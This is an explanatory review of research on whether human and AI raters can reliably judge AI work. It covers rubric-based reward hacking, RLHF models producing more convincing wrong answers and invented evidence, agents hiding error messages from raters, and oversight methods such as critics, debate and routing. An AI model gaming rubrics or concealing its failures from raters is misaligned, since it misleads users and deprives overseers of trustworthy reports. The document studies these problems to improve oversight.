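For such work, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI rater decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training on both rubrics and automatic checks did better than training on either alone.

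Rubrics give more detailed feedback than a single verdict, but models can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI rater awarding the points. At regular intervals, three stronger AI models checked the criteria that the rater newly counted as met. With the weak rater on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong rater, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In the rejected cases, the rater had typically given credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for something the answer only implied.

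A better AI rater didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the three checkers used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same checkers judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The rubrics had encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way an answer could go wrong.

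Adding up rubric points also causes problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics. Its score for covering the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that were never used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

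The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to test how the changes affected the rubric score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't help. Giving credit only when an answer met a whole group of related criteria recovered about a third of the loss, without any change to the wording of the criteria. Their full method, which also denies credit for a group when the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

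This could matter more for longer work, because a rubric for a forty-page report needs more criteria, which gives a model more ways to make up for missing the most important one. But the damage isn't universal, since AI raters working without a rubric mostly preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue. AI raters made nearly all of the judgments in both studies, so we don't know how strongly people would agree.

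*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no fixed template reliably earns points. This method can't add a criterion that the rubric's writers left out. With a rubric, people choose the criteria instead of judging the finished work, so an omission affects every answer the rubric scores.

### Training favors what raters miss

Human verdicts have the same weakness. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones. If they also approve 40% of the flawed ones, the share of approved work that is correct is

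0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%

If reviewers approve 64% of the flawed work, only 58% of the work they approve is sound. Training on approved work would still improve the model, but by 8 percentage points rather than the 19 in the first case.

The 40% approval rate for flawed outputs is an average, and training changes the mix of flaws behind it. Suppose raters approve outputs with obvious flaws 10% of the time and outputs with hidden flaws 90% of the time, as often as they approve correct work. For the average to be 40%, three-eighths of the flawed outputs must have hidden flaws. Now suppose each round of training produces a model whose outputs match the mix that raters approved in the previous round.

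| | Outputs that are correct | Outputs raters approve | Flawed outputs raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| After one round | 69% | 86% | 78% |
| After two rounds | 72% | 90% | 88% |

The model improves, but it can't get past 73% because raters can't tell hidden flaws from correct work. The rate of false approval more than doubles, even though the raters are just as good at spotting each kind of flaw as they were at the start. A developer who measured the raters' accuracy before training would badly overestimate how well they can check the trained model.

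In this example, training only filters what the model already does. Real training can also produce new kinds of hidden flaws, especially if they are easier to produce than correct work. If raters approved work with hidden flaws slightly more often than correct work, perhaps because it sounded more confident, eventually each further round would make the model worse.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

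*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. People checked the work of small models before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced readers, hired online, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the story, but stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

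The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Arena. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

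| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

False approvals rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points (given as percentages in the paper's summary), which are relative increases of 59% and 62%. The models barely improved at the tasks. Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a different selection of questions.

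Overall, raters' judgments of the first question-answering model were wrong 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% afterward, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The raters weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

RLHF made the model's errors harder to see. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for a wrong answer. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and it invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its incorrect programs had more tangled logic but often passed every test students wrote to check them. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem failed the student's first test but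 passed 58.3% of the full set.

As a check, the researchers also trained models on whether the work was actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the experiment and reported serious problems. During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the story. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so the language model could only learn to sound convincing.

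The critics then reran the version based on Arena votes. They used the full stories and a newer model that could handle them, and they let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement.

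According to the critics, the original researchers said they had left the information out on purpose, because real raters can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its setup as standard RLHF, and a developer would normally make sure a model could see the text it was answering questions about.

The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, so they haven't shown that people would judge the corrected model's errors more accurately. They also made only small checks of the programming task. About 30% of its problem descriptions were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. These faults are less severe, since most problems were still solvable, but they could have enlarged the effect.

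The measurements of people still hold. Raters with little time did approve many more wrong answers after this training, and a reward that can't detect errors did make the errors more convincing. But the claim that the question-answering results show what ordinary RLHF does no longer holds. The corrected run is evidence against it, since a reward model based on ordinary users' votes made the model more accurate once the right answer was within reach. That result isn't reassuring in every case, because a rater with an hour for a forty-page report has much the same problem as the reward model that never saw the story.

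The critics accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They question how large the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the usual way.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters see only part of what an agent did. It assumes an idealized rater who uses the visible part to form a sensible belief about what probably happened, then prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it learns how good a run looks instead of how good it is.

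For any way an agent might behave,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

where the last two terms measure how far the rater's estimates are too high or too low. Suppose training settles on behavior that has a higher apparent value than the best behavior but a lower true value. Then the rater's overestimates must have grown, their underestimates must have shrunk, or both. Lang and colleagues call growth in overestimates that makes an agent look better "deceptive inflation". They call it "overjustification" when an agent reduces underestimates at the expense of doing the job well. They proved that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on partial views leads away from the best behavior, provided that the same run always looks the same to the rater.

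In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose, using invented values, that a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5. If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors averages 3, and one that hides them averages 2.5.

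Suppose the rater sees no message about the installation in the log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The rater then values the missing message at −1, which is better than a visible failure. On average, hiding errors appears to the rater to be worth 4.5 and showing them only 3, so RLHF would teach the agent to hide them. RLHF would favor showing errors only if the rater were more than 80% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

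Overjustification happens when the rater is too suspicious rather than too trusting. Suppose a second program normally installs without any message, but the agent can choose to print a long log. Success is worth 10, or 9 with the log, because the user doesn't want to read it. If the rater thinks a missing message means success only 30% of the time and a skipped installation otherwise, a silent success looks worth only 3, so the agent learns to print the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week.

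More feedback doesn't help here, because the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons from a rater who makes no careless errors. Real raters are likely to do worse.

Knowing what the rater believes would help in some cases. If a developer knew that this rater takes a missing message to mean a 30% chance of success, they could work backward from the rater's choices to the rater's values. This recovers the values completely in the example with the long log, but not in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The rater's choices show only an average value for those two cases, so even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs could leave the agent with a reason to hide errors.

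Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behavior in any of them. The corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The correction needs much more information than the one in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, which adjusts only for how far to trust a rater's choices. A developer would have to know what each rater assumes about everything they didn't see. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause small errors only when the rater's choices are enough to determine the rater's values. In a 200-step run, raters probably have no definite beliefs about most of the steps they skipped. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, or combining many cheap judgments of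 partial records with a smaller number from raters who see everything.

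## Can helping the rater restore the signal?

Helping the rater can restore some of the signal. In several experiments, people with an AI assistant found more errors or answered more questions correctly than people without one. But even with help they missed a lot, and most of the tasks took minutes, while agents now work for hours or days.

Researchers call this kind of help scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge reliably on their own. The evidence comes almost entirely from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production.

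### Where the idea came from

The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, a developer would reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt can earn its reward by hiding the mess under a rug. *Concrete Problems* suggests making the careful judgment on a small share of attempts and having the robot learn which quick checks predict it.

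That helps when careful judgment is possible but takes a lot of time. Two years later, three papers addressed tasks that people can't judge well even with plenty of time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network as examples. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough information to judge an agent that does. Judging a transit system by its results would mean waiting about ten years.

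All three papers start from the concern that the range of tasks models can do will grow faster than the range people can judge. They all propose having models help with the judging, so that the two ranges grow together. This works only if judging a task is easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that this is true for many tasks.

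Their method, recursive reward modeling, begins with tasks that people can judge alone. People train an agent on those tasks, and that agent helps them judge a second agent's work on harder tasks. The second agent then helps them judge a third, and so on. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person might have helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

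Leike and colleagues also warned that training may push an aspect of the work in any direction if nobody assesses it. This later happened with medical rubrics that gave little weight to errors. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow from one stage to the next. Their example of peer review now looks too hopeful. They argued that judging a research paper is often much easier than writing one, and that peer reviewers do it routinely, but the NeurIPS experiments showed that reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

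### Splitting the task

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model answer the smaller questions in the next round. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask about costs, usefulness and risks, then split the question about costs into construction, maintenance and disruption.

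The paper tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly this way as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, and the paper says the results don't show whether people can split real tasks.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested splitting a long task into smaller pieces with human raters. A program cut each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens. A model summarized each section, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book, usually after four layers. Raters judged summaries using only the text the model had summarized at that step, so they never had to read the book. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and writing a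 summary took another hour, together over 50 times as long as a single piece of the split task.

Sampling saves a developer time because the model can learn from scattered sections of many books. Comparing two summaries of one section took about four minutes, including the time to read the section. Doing that for all 200 sections would take about 13 hours, slightly longer than reading the book. Someone who needs to know whether one particular forty-page report is sound doesn't save time this way.

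To test the finished model, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. The readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better, which suggests that people can agree quite well about very long material when they are paid to read all of it.

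Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Splitting the book caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. An early summary may also leave out a clue in a mystery because the clue looks trivial until the last chapter.

Errors also build up between layers. If each layer keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail survives all four layers only 66% of the time. Raters at the upper layers couldn't catch these losses, because they treated the summaries below as the truth. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than summaries at any single step.

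Feedback on the upper layers didn't help much either. A model trained only on the first group of sections and the summary above them did about as well as one trained on every layer. The researchers give several possible reasons, including too little tuning. Another is that raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so texts near the top were hard to judge even though splitting the task had kept them short.

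### Having a model point out flaws

A critic model points out possible faults to the rater without dividing the work into parts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the faults in short summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from a model and could adopt or edit them. For some summaries, the writer had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. The same writer later judged which criticisms were valid.

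| Summaries with a deliberate flaw | Without help | With the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

As the third row shows, people who saw a list of complaints were no less accurate than people working alone, so they apparently didn't just accept every complaint. Raters with help also didn't take noticeably longer, but they still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

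The result for preference comparisons was weaker. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people choose between two answers, using the combined verdict of five unaided people as the standard. Criticisms written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's criticisms produced a small one that could have been noise. The standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater who caught an error the five had missed would have been marked wrong.

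The critic also seemed to detect more flaws than it could explain, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A warning that a forty-page report contains a flaw somewhere doesn't save the rater much reading.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a later OpenAI project that trained a critic to point out bugs people had inserted into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions. The critic missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT, at least among bugs like those in its training data. The researchers then asked people to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". People with the critic did better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

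Critics have improved a lot since these experiments. The most encouraging recent result with people comes from *DeepFact*, where specialists became much more accurate when they could weigh an AI rater's evidence against their own. Part of the gain may have come from the specialists taking a second look.

Leike also described an attempt to make the work itself easier to check. Researchers trained one model to solve grade-school math problems correctly, another to write wrong solutions that looked right, and a small third model to tell which solutions were correct. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per problem judged the first model's solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate. However, the model trained to be checkable solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting a model solve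 a problem privately and then write a clear solution for the checker, but the team had not tried this.

### Letting two models argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner, so each model has a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim the paper leaves to experiment.

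A debate can be much shorter than the work it is about, because the two sides only pursue the point they disagree on. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The first model must then give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. The opponent picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

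Debate could help with claims that are hard to check alone, such as a review's claim that no trial has found a benefit from a treatment. An opponent can refute that claim by producing one trial that did. A judge who can only approve a proposal x answers questions of the form "is there an x that passes my check?" With an opponent, the question becomes "is there an x that passes my check whatever reply y the opponent gives?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "whatever" to the question. Irving and colleagues showed that enough turns can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the last small check wrong.

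It is hard to test debate on models that reason better than the judge, so the paper proposed giving debaters information that the judge lacks. In its experiment, the debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier rather than a person, saw only six of its pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, it reached the right verdict 88.9% of the time.

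*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarizes later experiments, which used questions about long stories. Debate did not make judges more accurate in a 2022 experiment, but it did in 2023 on the same set of questions, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran the debates or who took part. In a 2024 experiment with language models as debaters, both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

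A judge who lacks information can benefit from a single well-chosen quotation. It is less clear that debate helps a judge who has all the material but can't follow it. Irving and colleagues consider a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow their dispute to one step, but that step may still use concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues also worry that judges might believe whatever they already want to, and suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions they can't judge.

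Debate also fails if the honest model can't find the flaw in an argument. If the argument has 200 plausible steps and neither model can identify the wrong one, the honest model can't show the rater a specific error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different debate rules to address this problem.

Some newer studies use AI models instead of people as overseers. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and a game about hidden backdoors in code, and modeled how the overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability. Using models lets researchers study a wide range of gaps cheaply. But a weaker model and a person make different mistakes, so the results don't show how well people would do.

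### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Any test of these methods must check whether the helped rater was right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help but not the experts', and researchers then compare their answers with the experts' answers.

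The study used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers school, university and professional exams, so people mostly lacked the knowledge to answer. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but people had only five minutes per question. They could chat freely with the assistant. The researchers checked answers against existing answer keys instead of new expert judgments.

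The time limit makes an easy task resemble a hard one. Much like a rater with an hour for a forty-page report, a person with five minutes for a story has to rely on something else to find the important passage. But researchers still know the right answers, because people with enough time can read the whole story.

| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
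| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with enough time (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, and closed more than half of the gap to the experts on both tasks. They learned not to ask for the answer straight away. On the exam questions, they asked about facts and definitions first, or restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

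Help also seems to have affected whether people made the same mistakes. On MMLU, combining four people's votes added almost 9 points when they worked alone but less than 3 when they used the model, as we would expect if the model had led them into the same errors. On QuALITY, combining votes added 1 point without the model and 9 with it, perhaps because people working alone had little evidence to combine. Both patterns are uncertain, since each condition had four people and 100 questions.

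On the exam questions, people's confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy, which rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote was at the top of the confidence scale, it was still wrong on 16 of 84 exam questions and 11 of 89 story questions.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the study can support. They excluded one of the five people in each group because that person did far better alone than the others, and better than the model. The exclusion followed the study's design but made it harder to see cases where help is useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real raters don't, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

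The assistant's training matters too. Bowman's participants could question a model trained to be helpful. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had neither advantage, and the model's training made their judgments worse.

### Pieces that stay disputed

These methods try to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not be possible for some of the most important work. The paper examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, also co-wrote this one.

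They first object that some of the smaller questions will still call for judgment. For example, experts who agree about every measurement in an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model can still disagree about how far the results apply to a new, more capable one. The original proposals assumed that one person could answer each small question clearly and correctly. The same difficulty affects more ordinary work. If a market report uses a survey of shoppers in Madrid to recommend opening in Lisbon, a rater can check every figure in the survey and still not know how far the findings apply to Lisbon.

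Their other objection is that the separate answers may share errors, which makes them hard to combine. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will be misleading only about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that would make them all misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Studies by copies of the same agent are likely to share assumptions, and the people reviewing them may share biases. A rater could judge every study correctly, including its stated uncertainty, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

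One reply is that splitting a task can help even when the smaller questions are hard, as long as each is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but say nobody knows how often safety research meets that condition. Christiano and colleagues had set an even lower bar in 2018, arguing that a team of model copies needs to do only slightly better than one copy for the model to learn from it. This is a good answer to random mistakes, but it is less convincing when the person combining the answers holds a mistaken belief, since every round of training would then teach the model the same belief.

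Debate partly addresses the problem of shared assumptions. Irving and colleagues noted that some arguments rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point so that an opponent could attack overconfidence. An opponent could also argue that the ten studies aren't independent because they share an assumption. But the opponent would have to know about the assumption, and the judge would have to decide how much it matters, which is another disputed judgment.

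Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving people fewer results to check and combine. An agent could produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. They also propose testing non-experts on finished research projects that the models haven't seen and whose outcomes are known, or hiding errors across a collection of papers and recording which errors people miss even with AI help. These tests would be slow and expensive, but they would be much closer to real long tasks than a five-minute question about a story.

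## Where do human judgments stop adding accuracy?

An assistant can make a rater more accurate and still leave the rater less accurate than the AI judging alone. A developer paying for human judgments therefore needs to know what they add to a signal it already has. The point at which they stop being worth collecting, the crossover, can mean any of four things:

- people do no better than chance;
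- an AI rater is more accurate than people;
- adding people's judgments to the AI rater's no longer improves accuracy;
- checking a piece of work costs more than doing it again.

People can be much less accurate than an AI rater overall and still improve its results, if they are right about some of the items it gets wrong. Suppose a developer gives people a share s of the items, and on those items people are right with probability h and the AI rater with probability m. Overall accuracy is then s × (h − m) higher than if the AI rater judged everything. Human judgments therefore add accuracy if the developer can find items where h is above m. People's accuracy on the remaining items doesn't matter, because the AI rater judges those.

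*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of many experiments. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone, and people find it harder to add anything when the AI is already better at the task. Teams do better when people are the stronger partner, or when the AI handles only part of the task.

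### Sending people the sentences the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for items where people could still help an AI rater that was more accurate than they were. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. Then 475 crowd workers judged the sentences using their own online research.

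The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the job. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the evidence it found and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, and sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower to people.

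| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Single crowd workers | 75.1% | |
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI rater, with crowd workers judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with crowd workers seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Because crowd workers made many of the same mistakes, their majorities fell well short of the roughly 90% that independent raters would have reached, and hiring more of them was unlikely to close the gap with the AI rater. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the first wave's majorities, without explaining the difference from 80.6%.)

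Routing helped because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. Based on the table, the AI rater was right on about 92% of the sentences above the cutoff, and its accuracy fell by more than 30 points below it. The crowd workers' accuracy fell only from about 82% to 71%. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences below the cutoff, which made up 14.6% of the total, so routing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

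The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain may be slightly overstated. But a range of cutoffs gave some improvement, and routing helped again when they collected new ratings of the same sentences.

### Evidence without a verdict

The AI assistant was less accurate on these 280 sentences than the people it was assisting, so it isn't obvious that it could help them. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help, each with a different group of raters. Some groups saw the AI's full output, including its reasoning and verdict, while others saw only part of it.

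| What single raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Seeing the AI's verdict helped people a lot when it was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence helped less when the verdict was right but did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a passage can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

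Evidence alone was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant gain. But with nine forms tested, at least one result that strong (p = 0.023) would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if none of them helped. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a very short debate, were right 64.9% of the time. This is a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and raters were shown twice as much text as in any other condition.

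We can also use these rates to estimate roughly where people stop adding accuracy on this task. Let a be the AI's accuracy on some group of sentences. A rater with the evidence would be right with probability 0.793a + 0.640(1 − a), which is higher than a only if a is below about 0.76. For a rater without help, the limit is about 0.68. The calculation assumes that people do no better on easier sentences, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, the best confidence cutoffs in the study never exceeded 0.75.

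### Why the benefit faded

In a third wave, the same pool of crowd workers judged the sentences again. Single raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

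Jain and colleagues think the raters had improved with practice, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks. That would explain both results, because someone who has learned to find good sources gains less from a list of them, and a more accurate rater loses more accuracy by following a weak AI verdict. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, while the raters were right 74% of the time. By contrast, a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% right raised unaided accuracy on these sentences only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance.

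Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may also have come from practice, because the researchers had opened the 91.3% round to everyone who had taken part before. Single raters with the evidence were right 75.1% of the time in that round, only a point better than the practiced raters of the third wave without it. In the third wave, routing gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence. The gain from routing looks solid, but the gain from evidence may apply only to raters who are new to the job.

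If a newer AI rater were right on 80% of the sentences it was least sure about, handing those sentences to people who are right 74% of the time would make the results worse. Scores based on the human answer key may already understate the AI's lead, since the AI is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the key.

### Nine kinds of question

Judging a single sentence is very different from judging a forty-page report. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources, some of which involve long texts or records of an agent's work. About 420 crowd workers with fact-checking experience answered the questions, with three to five people per question. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times. The researchers used 40% of the questions to set the routing rules and the rest to test them.

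| Task | Majority of people | AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a chatbot with a hidden agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | −1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 19.3% | 6.8 |
| Spotting a chatbot that defends false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% | 8.4 |
| Spotting sabotage in an agent's record | 42.2% | 57.8% | 15.6 |
| Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% | 16.6 |
| Questions that need a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% | 17.3 |
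| Questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 19.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 23.9 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 31.9 |
| All except short factual questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 19.0 |

The researchers left the short factual questions out of the routing tests because the AI got nearly all of them right. On the other 952 questions, the best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points (about four questions) better than the AI alone. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so we can't conclude from it whether routing helped.

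The 19-point gap exists partly because the researchers looked for datasets on which AI does much better than laypeople. It also isn't quite a comparison of people with AI, since participants could use AI tools to look things up, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. But participants had no special expertise and were asked to spend no more than ten minutes on a question.

That time limit probably explains much of the result for long stories. Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment with questions from the same source, in which people with five minutes got 48.6% right, while readers with enough time would get an estimated 93.5%. Xu and colleagues used only the harder questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but GPT-5-mini probably did better than people who hadn't finished the story and worse than people who had.

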